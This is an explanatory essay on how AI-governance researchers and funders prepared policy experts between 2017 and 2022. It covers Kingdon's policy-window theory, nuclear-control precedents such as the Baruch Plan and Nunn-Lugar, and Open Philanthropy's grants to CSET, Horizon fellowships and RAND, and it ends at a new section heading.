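# Preparing AI policy experts before a crisis: the plan and the test of 2023

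## The plan: build expertise first, advise when the moment comes

Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of researchers and funders, many of them linked to the University of Oxford or to the American foundation Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), worked out a "preparation strategy" for influencing how governments would handle advanced artificial intelligence. They expected AI to become one of the most important political issues of the coming decades, but did not think they yet knew which laws to ask for. They argued that most of the useful work open to them was preparation. They would build up people with technical and political expertise, help them earn credibility, and get them close to decision-makers, so that governments would have trusted advisers when the time came to decide. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the politics of AI started moving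 sooner than many of the planners had expected.

A few technical terms recur in the policies that followed. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators can measure it without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or failures, including by deliberately attacking it, which is called red-teaming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, is developing tests for misuse and for scenarios in which people lose control of a system, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

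### What a policy window is

The planners were betting on a policy window, political scientists' term for a short period when a problem has political attention and new policy can pass. The idea comes from John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* was based on a study of US federal politics.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop ideas and sometimes finished solutions. The political stream covers the national mood, election results, changes of administration and pressure from interest groups. The streams mostly run separately, but now and then a window opens and somebody can join them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call this coupling in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon calls the person who joins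 the streams a policy entrepreneur. This person has put a great deal of time and energy into a favoured solution and can show officials that it answers the problem they are suddenly worried about.

Attention shifts quickly from one problem to the next, but a workable proposal for major change can take years or decades to develop, as its supporters float it, revise it and get other specialists used to it. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon's conclusion that once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful policy entrepreneurs therefore keep a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

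Cairney adds some qualifications that matter for AI. Governments can shorten the process by importing a policy that another country or an international body has already refined. In a deep enough crisis the usual rules may not apply, because the old ideas and the people who held them lose their standing. And when a window closes, governments often have only a vague answer to a badly defined problem. British policymakers, for example, were enthusiastic about "prevention" in public services, meaning intervening earlier in people's lives, but hardly discussed how to do it.

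Policy windows also close, and Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, drawing on a later edition of Kingdon's book, lists the usual reasons: the problem seems fixed, people decide the effort isn't making progress, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges.

People use the vocabulary of Kingdon's framework far more than they apply the framework itself. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or the main later accounts of the framework, but only 334 met their test for applying it. This looseness is a problem here because it is easy to call something a "window" in hindsight. If a window is whatever came before a new law, then every new law confirms the theory. To test the theory, one has to look for attention separately from the policy.

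### The early statements, 2017 to 2020

Brundage's 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* gives career advice to people who want to enter the field. Brundage wrote it for 80,000 Hours while a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. The guide separates short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term ones that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt specifically with highly capable future systems, and considered research on them urgent, partly because some questions are easier to settle before interests become entrenched. But putting long-term policy into practice would probably not become critical for years, and nobody could say which institution would matter most by then.

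So the advice was to build what 80,000 Hours calls career capital (skills, contacts, reputation), to aim for increasingly senior posts in government or a major AI company, and to move into or out of government when power shifts. Brundage also warned that people could do harm by mistake. An adviser who tells officials that machine intelligence will give them an edge over rivals, and says too little about cooperation, may make an arms race more likely. Shoddy or sensational analysis could discredit the field.

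Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, went further that September. Flynn was the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, but the post was personal and aimed at readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Flynn saw a bottleneck in the big questions about advanced AI, which were so tangled that hardly anyone could make progress on them. Until someone did, work on actual policy was "mostly stalled". Flynn thought nobody knew whether there should be a national AI laboratory, strict liability for AI accidents, or tighter or looser intellectual property law. Flynn also reported wide agreement in the community that proposing concrete policy too early would be a mistake, because policy is path dependent. It is hard to pass a law that is the opposite of one you recently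 lobbied for, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

Flynn found only three or perhaps four recommendations that seemed sound under almost any circumstances: funding safety research, committing to a principle of common good, avoiding arms races and, tentatively, funding joint research projects between governments in neutral countries. Brundage, who reviewed a draft, raised concerns about the fourth because big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue. He pointed out that governments could instead subsidise developers who open themselves to inspection.

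In the meantime, Flynn advised everyone else to get into positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, and wait. Once the direction became clear, there might be only "a very narrow window of time" for a large and rapid mobilisation, so Flynn placed a high value on being able to move at short notice. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is good evidence of what Flynn, one of the field's organisers, believed in 2017, but not of Flynn's views today.

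By 2019 the advice had narrowed to the US government. 80,000 Hours had hired Niel Bowerman as its specialist on AI policy careers, and its researchers had talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers, among others. The resulting article, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), argued that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in and around Washington. The version revised in July 2023 bases this on an estimate that at least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, filling those offices takes about 200 people.

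That revision also acknowledges that the median person following the advice would have little effect, because several conditions would all have to hold, which was unlikely. An adviser would have to be in the right place at the right time, with the right expertise and the foresight to act well, and AI's development would have to contain "critical junctures", moments at which a choice locks in a path. 80,000 Hours recommended the career anyway, for the sake of the few who would have a very large effect. The strategy is therefore hard to judge, since it could succeed even if nine in ten of the people it trained achieved nothing in particular.

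*Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, GovAI's short summary of the year 2020, describes much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", meaning an opportunity to create long-lasting institutions that shape later decisions. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute.) Such institutions have to constrain people now and still leave room to adjust as circumstances change. This is a more demanding goal than having a good adviser ready to help with one decision, because the opportunity is wasted if the institution is gone five years later.

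### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Dafoe, GovAI's director, made the fullest argument for the strategy in September 2020. In *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020), he used what he called a simple two-stage model to explain what research on the subject is for.

The plan has two stages. The first consists of everything researchers do beforehand that might help people make good decisions about AI. In the second, company executives, generals, diplomats, heads of state, AI researchers and activists make the important decisions. Dafoe calls the results of the first stage assets. They include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and those advisers' credibility, authority and connections.

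People disagree about which assets are worth paying for. Under what Dafoe calls the product model, a funder pays for written answers to important questions. This suits a well-defined problem such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what success would look like. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from the research's effects on people. Research draws in experts from other disciplines, makes the researchers more competent, gives intellectual authority to those with thoughtful views, widens the network, and helps to screen, train and place junior staff. Dafoe put "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research in these assets rather than in the written product. A report could therefore be worth funding even if no minister reads it, provided its writer later advises one.

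The 80% figure is a guess, and Dafoe gave no method for it. For technical research on AI safety, he thought the written product accounted for more of the value, though still under half. He added in a note that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem comes into focus, grows urgent and demands a written solution. The extreme case would be drafting the constitution of an important new institution, and even there the drafters' unwritten knowledge would count. This implies that the 80% is an estimate for quiet years, and that the balance should shift towards documents as the opportunity to advise arises.

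Even someone who accepts the field-building model may do best to concentrate on producing good papers. Dafoe compares this to government funding of basic science, where officials award grants on the merits of the research, but the political case for funding it rests on by-products such as trained people, talent networks and spin-off companies.

Dafoe's example of a problem that is hard to plan for in advance is international control of AI, in a world where military competition has made AI research dangerous. Dafoe predicted that any attempt to solve it many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". The right plan would depend on the role and strength of governments, the nature of the risks, how people perceive those risks, the points at which anyone could control AI research, where the technology was heading, and the rest of geopolitics. If each of those six factors could take only three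 forms, there would be 729 different situations, and a detailed plan would fit only one or a few of them.

Trying to write the plan could still be worthwhile, because someone who has tried knows where the complications lie and which solutions fail, and can apply that knowledge to whatever situation arises. Dafoe quotes Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He says he learned a great deal about international control that was hard to put into writing but that he could draw on in a particular case. He also cites the failed attempt at international control of nuclear weapons after 1945 to argue that experts need trusted access to the people who have power "in the room", as well as knowledge.

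This reasoning is strong for an arms-control treaty whose parties, terms and technology are all unknown. It is much weaker for a requirement to report large training runs to a government, or for an office that tests models before release, because a 2019 draft of either policy might have needed little more than new numbers. The 2020 essay does not make this distinction.

### Waiting for clarity, and the case against it

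The funder's reasoning was similar to Flynn's. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that Open Philanthropy did not know which intermediate goals to pursue. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser calls this doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm "sign uncertainty", and it can greatly weaken the case for a grant. For example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing would have an expected value of 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If half of that 60% were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value would drop to 10 units, and each would cost $100,000. A funder who reasons this way will prefer to support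 research, training and general advice to governments rather than campaigns for a bill, as Open Philanthropy did.

So the planners agreed on what to do first and disagreed, more quietly, on what they were waiting for.

| | What the moment would look like | What to do until then |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Shifts in power; practice becomes critical only after some years | Build career capital, keep options open, avoid doing harm |
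| Flynn | Possibly a very narrow window, once strategy is clear | Take up positions of influence, hold back concrete proposals |
| 80,000 Hours | Critical junctures, hard to place in advance | Send hundreds of people towards US government roles |
| GovAI | A "constitutional moment" for lasting institutions | Inform the design of institutions as they emerge |
| Dafoe | Specific decisions of unpredictable shape | Build competence, capacity, credibility and access |

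In Flynn's plan, researchers first untangle the strategic questions, and then a large number of well-placed people push in the direction that has become clear. Dafoe thought the uncertainty may last right up to the decision, so he wanted to build up a varied range of people who can adapt. The difference matters a great deal if the chance to act comes while everyone is still confused. Dafoe's advisers would have trained for that situation, but Flynn's people would not yet know which direction to push in.

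Not all of them had a crisis in mind, either. For Brundage or GovAI, the opportunity to advise could equally have been a change of administration or a new international body that needed a charter. The idea of experts waiting for an emergency is clearer in later restatements. 80,000 Hours told readers in 2025 to build expertise and connections before an issue is "hot", and gave the example of COVID-19, when long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight.

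*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was conducted because limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck, five years after Flynn had made the same complaint. It was sent in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to 229 people thought to be knowledgeable about the field, and 107 replied. The survey asked for each respondent's overall plan for surviving advanced AI and their views on funding 53 possible intermediate goals.

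In 2017, a commenter on Flynn's post who claimed an inside view of Washington anticipated this problem, arguing that the uncertainty might never lift because further study does not settle questions of this kind. Others were already acting. China had just published a national AI strategy, and American think tanks were opening AI programmes. If the people most worried about advanced AI kept quiet, those with less concern for rigour or public welfare would propose policies, gain a reputation for doing so, and be harder to dislodge later. Inaction, the commenter wrote, "will mean the implementation of less considered policy." The commenter also argued that speaking early would lead officials to think of AI first in terms of safety rather than military advantage. It would get critics working on the proposals, and any reversible mistakes would happen while they could still do little damage.

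A second commenter under the same post objected to the research programme itself. The commenter argued that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes, and that governments are no simpler. The commenter thought people should instead work inside the institutions, even on minor issues, because that is how they would come to understand them. This objection supports the half of the preparation strategy that involves getting people into government, but undercuts the idea that they should wait there for instructions from Oxford.

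The first commenter's case is close to Kingdon's, although the comment does not mention him. If officials accept proposals only after years of exposure, proposals held back until the strategy is clear will not be ready. Dafoe's position is also harder to reconcile with Kingdon's than it looks. Both wanted people near power before the window opened, but Dafoe wanted them to bring judgement rather than the finished proposals that Kingdon's entrepreneurs bring. In practice the Oxford group, which had a core team of nine, hedged by producing proposals as well. GovAI (2020) reported that in 2020 alone its researchers had put forward the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would commit in advance to share extreme profits, and had sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI strategy.

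### Five claims that events can test

The strategy rests on five claims, and the first four must all hold for it to succeed fully. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 24% of the time. The claims are not actually independent, since a big enough scare might both create an opening for new policy and give the experts access to policymakers, but the calculation shows why partial success is the most likely result.

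1. A window will open. A sharp rise in official attention, visible in hearings, summits and the speeches of heads of government, would support this, provided it came with real opportunities to make rules. Attention that grew slowly enough for latecomers to retrain would count against it, as would a burst of alarm that led to no decisions. Timing matters as well. Someone who read Brundage in 2017 and took a two-year master's degree would have had about three years of work experience by the end of 2022, which is rarely enough for seniority in government. A window that opens before the advisers have grown up is not much better than no window.

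2. Prepared people will gain access. It is not enough to find them in the room. The supporting evidence would be officials who turned to them because of expertise or connections built beforehand, in posts that would otherwise have gone to someone with different views. If governments relied mainly on company executives, famous scientists and their own civil servants, the claim would look weak, and it would look weak too if the prepared advisers were people whom any government would have hired anyway. Some influence will stay invisible. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they did good more often by stopping harmful policies than by starting helpful ones, and a policy that someone stopped leaves little behind for an outsider to find.

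3. General competence can be turned into policy quickly. Here Dafoe and Kingdon predict different things, and dates can help to separate them. If advisers wrote the decisive proposals after November 2022, for circumstances that nobody had foreseen, and officials could put them into effect, Dafoe was right. If the measures that passed had circulated in papers for years, then the written product was worth more than a fifth. And if governments adopted only broad commitments with the details missing, as with British "prevention" policy, neither kind of preparation was enough.

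4. The results will last. GovAI's "constitutional moment" requires this, and the other versions need it to some degree. Laws that survive a change of government are the best evidence. Next come offices that keep their staff, budget and technical work even if a new minister changes the name on the door. The American system makes this a hard test, since a president can direct federal agencies by executive order and the next president can revoke the order with a signature. Evidence against the claim would include revocation, an exodus of experts, or an institution that keeps its title and drops its purpose. A revoked policy may still have trained people or set a pattern that companies and other countries follow, so the text alone does not decide the matter.

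5. Holding back earlier costs little. This is the claim that the 2017 commenter attacked, and it is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun 2018 with a louder lobby. It would gain support if concrete proposals from those years turned out to be wrong, harmful or ignored. It would lose support if other people's ideas had filled the gap by 2023, or if well-placed advisers found themselves without a draft that officials had already got used to. The most useful evidence comes from comparing governments, in particular one whose officials had begun drafting AI law before ChatGPT with one whose officials had not.

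## Two nuclear precedents the planners relied on

The planners had no AI cases to learn from, so they argued from the history of nuclear weapons. Dafoe used the failed attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Muehlhauser opened his 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Most people who have written about that programme consider it a great success.

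### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, needed a position to take to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government dam and electricity agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, supplied the physics. The other three were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. The group first met on 23 January and delivered its report on 16 March. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) say that they began far apart and without a plan.

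The consultants started with the common idea at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check, but they gave it up. Producing atomic power involves much of the same work as producing a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful factory was really for. One plant for separating uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. Able people would not want a job that was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith. An agency that did no research of its own could not search for a factory that worked on a principle it had never heard of. Countries would also suspect one another of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

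They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous activities from individual nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that produced bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, under supervision, build power stations that used "denatured" fuel, which is hard to turn into a weapon. This would make enforcement much simpler, because anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation and nobody would have to work out the owner's intentions. The scheme relied on the physical fact that nobody could make atomic explosives or power on a useful scale without uranium.

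Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, with bomb design last, and could keep making bombs until a later point that the plan left open. The report acknowledges that sharing this knowledge would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which the consultants expected to end anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as one year out of five.

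### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch would have preferred to write his own proposal, but after several months of argument he accepted the plan largely as it stood. His one major change was to insist on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The consultants had left out penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and discussion of how to check compliance afterwards. He also proposed keeping the veto.

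Neither side changed its position in the next six months. At the end of December the UN commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in a dispatch collected in *1946*, called the vote "a historic agreement on major principles". By early 1947 the plan had failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

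Dafoe concludes from this that individuals matter. The plan would not have existed without technically brilliant people such as Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe therefore calls for adaptable experts with trusted access to the people in power.

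The history supports his point about access less well than he suggests. The consultants of 1946 had extraordinary access. Within two months their draft was in front of Acheson, Bush and Groves, and with one major change it became the American position. But they could not choose the negotiator or make Stalin want an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces cables from Stalin's papers. The cables show that the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, got Stalin's permission in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals, after the Americans had attacked them for leaving it out. The Wilson Center interprets the Soviet position as an effort to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative, which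 did not mean that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet scientists were meanwhile working with information that spies had taken from Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to the laboratory's history.

The Americans were not very flexible either. They refused to give up their bombs before adequate controls were working, and Department of Energy historians found that officials never considered concessions on the Authority itself or on the order of the stages. A more tactful man than Baruch might have made refusal more embarrassing for the Soviets, but it is hard to see how he could have won their agreement.

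Groves is also an awkward example for the argument. Dafoe says in a note that Groves did a great deal to persuade American decision-makers that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time, and that he could do so because he controlled the information about weapons and uranium supplies. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves was the kind of expert the preparation strategy aims to produce, one whom powerful people trusted, but he was wrong about how long the monopoly would last, which was the question that mattered most. An expert's access to decision-makers helps only if the expert's judgement is good or somebody else in the room knows enough to object.

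The evidence for adaptable experts is stronger. Five men who began without a plan produced one in seven weeks, and Acheson's committee warmly recommended it. But they had earlier work to build on. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a longer study of the same episode, traces the search for ways to control atomic energy back to 1944.

### From grant to statute in 1991

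The work that led to Nunn-Lugar began in 1983 with a grant programme aimed at a different problem. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large private foundation, started Avoiding Nuclear War, which paid for research on nuclear policy and for meetings between American and Soviet experts. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, later recalled telling grantees that he did not know when, if ever, anyone would use their work. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years. Researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford used this money and Carnegie's to develop "cooperative security", the idea that the two rivals should secure and reduce their arsenals openly and together.

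In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and by Muehlhauser's figures it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear facilities. A Harvard team led by Ashton Carter, a physicist who had moved into security policy, wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, on what might happen to the weapons. Hamburg called it a "quick and dirty" study that took a couple of months. Carter argued that the system for controlling the weapons was only as stable as the society around it, and that the United States should pay to help keep them safe. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) says the report came from a task force that Carnegie funded through Brookings, and that it "led to the development of" the Act. It doesn't say how much Carnegie gave.

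Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review for the charity evaluator GiveWell, gathered the accounts of people who took part and of later historians. They give this sequence:

| 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August | Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposes $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Senator Sam Nunn returns from Moscow worried about the weapons |
| Late October to 15 November | Four Soviet visitors, among them a deputy minister of atomic energy, ask Washington for help storing and dismantling warheads |
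| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin, both Democrats, withdraw a joint amendment after strong opposition |
| 19 November | Hamburg brings Carter to brief Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar; Carter and three Senate aides start drafting the same day |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing at breakfast for 16 senators of both parties |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
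| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it |

The Senate's version offered $500 million from the Pentagon's budget, and the final law set aside $400 million for the weapons work. In their memoir, Carter and William Perry, who led the Stanford research, date the Senate vote to 28 November, Thanksgiving Day, but a National Defense University case study dates it to 25 November.

### Did the report cause the law?

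In Muehlhauser's account, foundations paid for a report, its authors briefed two senators and helped draft a bill, and the United States went on to dismantle thousands of warheads. Nunn said in 1995 that the report had "an astounding effect". But Carter and Perry recall in their memoir, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, that the senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme for joint action" when Carter arrived. Nunn did not get the idea from Harvard, since he had met Gorbachev after the coup and had already tried to pass a bill with Aspin.

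The stronger claim is that the report changed other senators' minds. Nunn and Lugar called the change the most abrupt shift in Senate opinion they had seen. Soskis notes that several of the accounts treat the failed Nunn-Aspin amendment as a sort of scientific control, because Congress rejected the idea before senators heard Carter and accepted it afterward. But other things changed in those twelve days too. The new bill dropped the earlier provisions on converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing retired officers, and it had a Republican sponsor. Carter and Perry also say that not all the support at the breakfast came from concern about the weapons, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

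Another explanation credits the Soviet visitors. Kutchesfahani, who interviewed participants for a 2010 doctoral thesis, argues that they turned the discussion from humanitarian aid to American security, and Lugar later emphasised warnings from Russian leaders. Soskis doubts that the visitors caused this shift, because American researchers had also been making the security argument. The timing also weakens the explanation, since the deputy minister appealed to senators in late October and the amendment still failed in November.

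Richard Combs, one of the aides who drafted the bill, says the report "reinforced" Nunn's conviction, a more modest word than "astounding". The report gave the senators a detailed account, from outside politics, of how Soviet control could fail, at a time when their colleagues thought they were asking for foreign aid. A former member of the Harvard group told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not come to sell any particular programme, and that Nunn's interest had made the team work faster and sharpened the study's focus. The same person said that Congress might have lacked the content for a law without the study, but that the researchers would never have got their ideas into one without Nunn, Lugar and Aspin. Soskis thinks Nunn could possibly have passed a similar bill without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly. Soskis leaves open how much of the report's text went into the law.

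Speed was very important because Congress was days away from its recess and the Soviet Union ceased to exist on 26 December. If that reading is right, the grants saved time, perhaps a few months, when it mattered most. This claim is smaller than Carnegie's and more believable. Kohler, whose 2007 case study Muehlhauser cites for the funding, also warns that drawing a straight line from the grants to the Act "would be a gross oversimplification".

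This episode supports Dafoe's field-building model better than the one he chose. The people Carnegie had prepared for a superpower confrontation proved useful when the Soviet Union collapsed, sooner than almost anyone had expected. The decisive document was new, but the people who wrote it had worked on related problems for years and already knew the senators from Carnegie's meetings. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for Nunn, Lugar, Carter and Perry to visit Russia and Ukraine, after which Congress restored some of the provisions missing from the 1991 bill. Perry later became Secretary of Defense under President Clinton, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme.

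### Conditions that may not recur

Muehlhauser says in a note that he uses the Act only as an example of technology governance having a large impact by reducing a catastrophic risk. He does not suggest that AI risks resemble loose warheads, or that AI arms control is urgent. The caution is sensible, because 1991 was an unusually favourable case. The danger came from weapons that people could count and locate, and the remedy was to pay for transporting, storing and destroying them. Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Lugar could win Republican support. The Soviet side was asking for help, whereas in 1946 it had been determined to build a bomb. Because the result was an act of Congress, no later president could cancel it alone.

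By 2013 the programme had eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles and 7,616 warheads, 7,514 of them by the end of 2009. In 1994 American teams also removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, which Carnegie Corporation of New York estimated was enough for 20 to 30 bombs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained early on that the programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy that spent money on officers' housing and did little to destroy weapons. The later totals rebut much of this criticism, although they include some weapons that Moscow would have scrapped anyway under arms treaties.

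People now disagree about whether one of the results was good. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, with American money and under American pressure, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about his part in persuading Ukraine to do so. Mariana Budjeryn, a Harvard researcher who has studied the decision for years, thinks it was right.

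The Defense Department still runs the programme more than three decades after the vote, and it now works on biological threats and infectious disease as well as nuclear and chemical weapons. Cooperation with Russia lasted about 21 years. In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the agreement underlying the work, which expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement kept some joint projects on nuclear materials going until the end of 2014, when Russia, after annexing Crimea, told the United States it would end most of them too.

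## Washington before ChatGPT: funded advisers and the 2022 chip export controls

Carnegie had been paying for nuclear expertise for eight years before Congress needed it. Open Philanthropy made a similar bet on AI in January 2019, when it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By the middle of 2022, CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, and one of its founding fellows, Ben Buchanan, had both gone to work in the White House. That October, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US government cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, partly by a method CSET researchers had described in print two years earlier.

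### A think tank of people Washington already knew

Open Philanthropy gave reasons similar to Dafoe's on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It said that nobody could yet foresee the details that good decisions would depend on, so sound advice over many years was worth paying for. CSET would brief officials, write reports with practical options, and train staff and students for "key roles within the policy community".

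Its founders had substantial government experience. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of open sources on Chinese science and technology. Jamie Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the highest military appeals court. Open Philanthropy had also confidentially asked people in defence and intelligence what they thought of Matheny.

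Hiring people who were already senior meant nobody had to wait a decade for policymakers to listen to them, but it also makes it harder to say what the $55 million achieved. A president looking for someone to coordinate technology policy in 2021 might well have chosen a former head of IARPA even without the grant. The money probably made more difference to the research staff, who got time and data to study narrow subjects such as chip-making equipment, and to younger people for whom CSET was a first job in policy.

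The grant page also lists the project's risks. The work might be premature, because the risks of advanced AI were still poorly understood. CSET could also do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so prompting regulation too early. The case for the grant depended so much on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. Dewey Murdick, who took over as director, told The Hoya, in *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new money validated the centre's work.

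### Fellowships, RAND and the sums

The next project also came out of CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped start the centre, was recruiting staff for it in 2019 and kept meeting engineers and scientists who knew the technology but had never worked in policy. He recalled in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that hiring them was risky and that there were few training programmes to send them to. Zwetsloot designed a fellowship, and Open Philanthropy ran it under its own name for the first year, until he and his colleagues had set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

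More offices wanted fellows than could get one. The original call for applicants, which closed in September 2021, mentions that an older programme, TechCongress, received seven placement offers for every fellow it selected in 2020. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows the year before. Open Philanthropy offered its recruits several weeks of training, introductions to hiring managers and a salary. Because so many offices went without a fellow, Horizon's people probably added to the supply of technical staff more than they displaced anyone.

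The first class of 15 fellows started in 2022, only several months before ChatGPT's release. Based on the host offices that Open Philanthropy names, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate, where Max Katz joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The program cost about $191,000 per fellow, including training and some payments to hosts.

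Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, came later, in 2023. Matheny had become RAND's president in July 2022 and could spend the gifts as he saw fit. He put the first, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. Because these gifts came after ChatGPT, they show the funder expanding once the policy window had opened, and provide little evidence about the earlier preparation.

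Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) made the sums widely known. They mostly match the funder's own records.

| Recipient and date | Sum in press reports | Funder's grant pages |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019 | $55 million | $55 million |
| CSET, 2021 | $42 million | $8 million in January, $38.92 million in August |
| First fellowship class, 2022 | nearly $3 million | $2,869,940 |
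| RAND, April 2023 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| RAND, May 2023 | $10 million for biosecurity | no page matches this date and purpose |
| RAND, October 2023 | not yet reported | $10.5 million for several projects |
| RAND, after April 2023 | not reported | $2.5 million |

The three grants to CSET therefore total $101.92 million, which is consistent with The Hoya's report of more than $100 million. The commonly cited figure of $97 million omits the January 2021 grant from Open Philanthropy and slightly overstates the August one. The details of RAND's funding are less clear. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the $10.5 million to October 2023 and lists a China research centre and RAND's graduate school among its uses, so the biosecurity money that Politico dated to May may be a separate gift. Open Philanthropy gave the $2.5 million for the same training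 programme and research fund as the April gift.

### How a university lends an official to the White House

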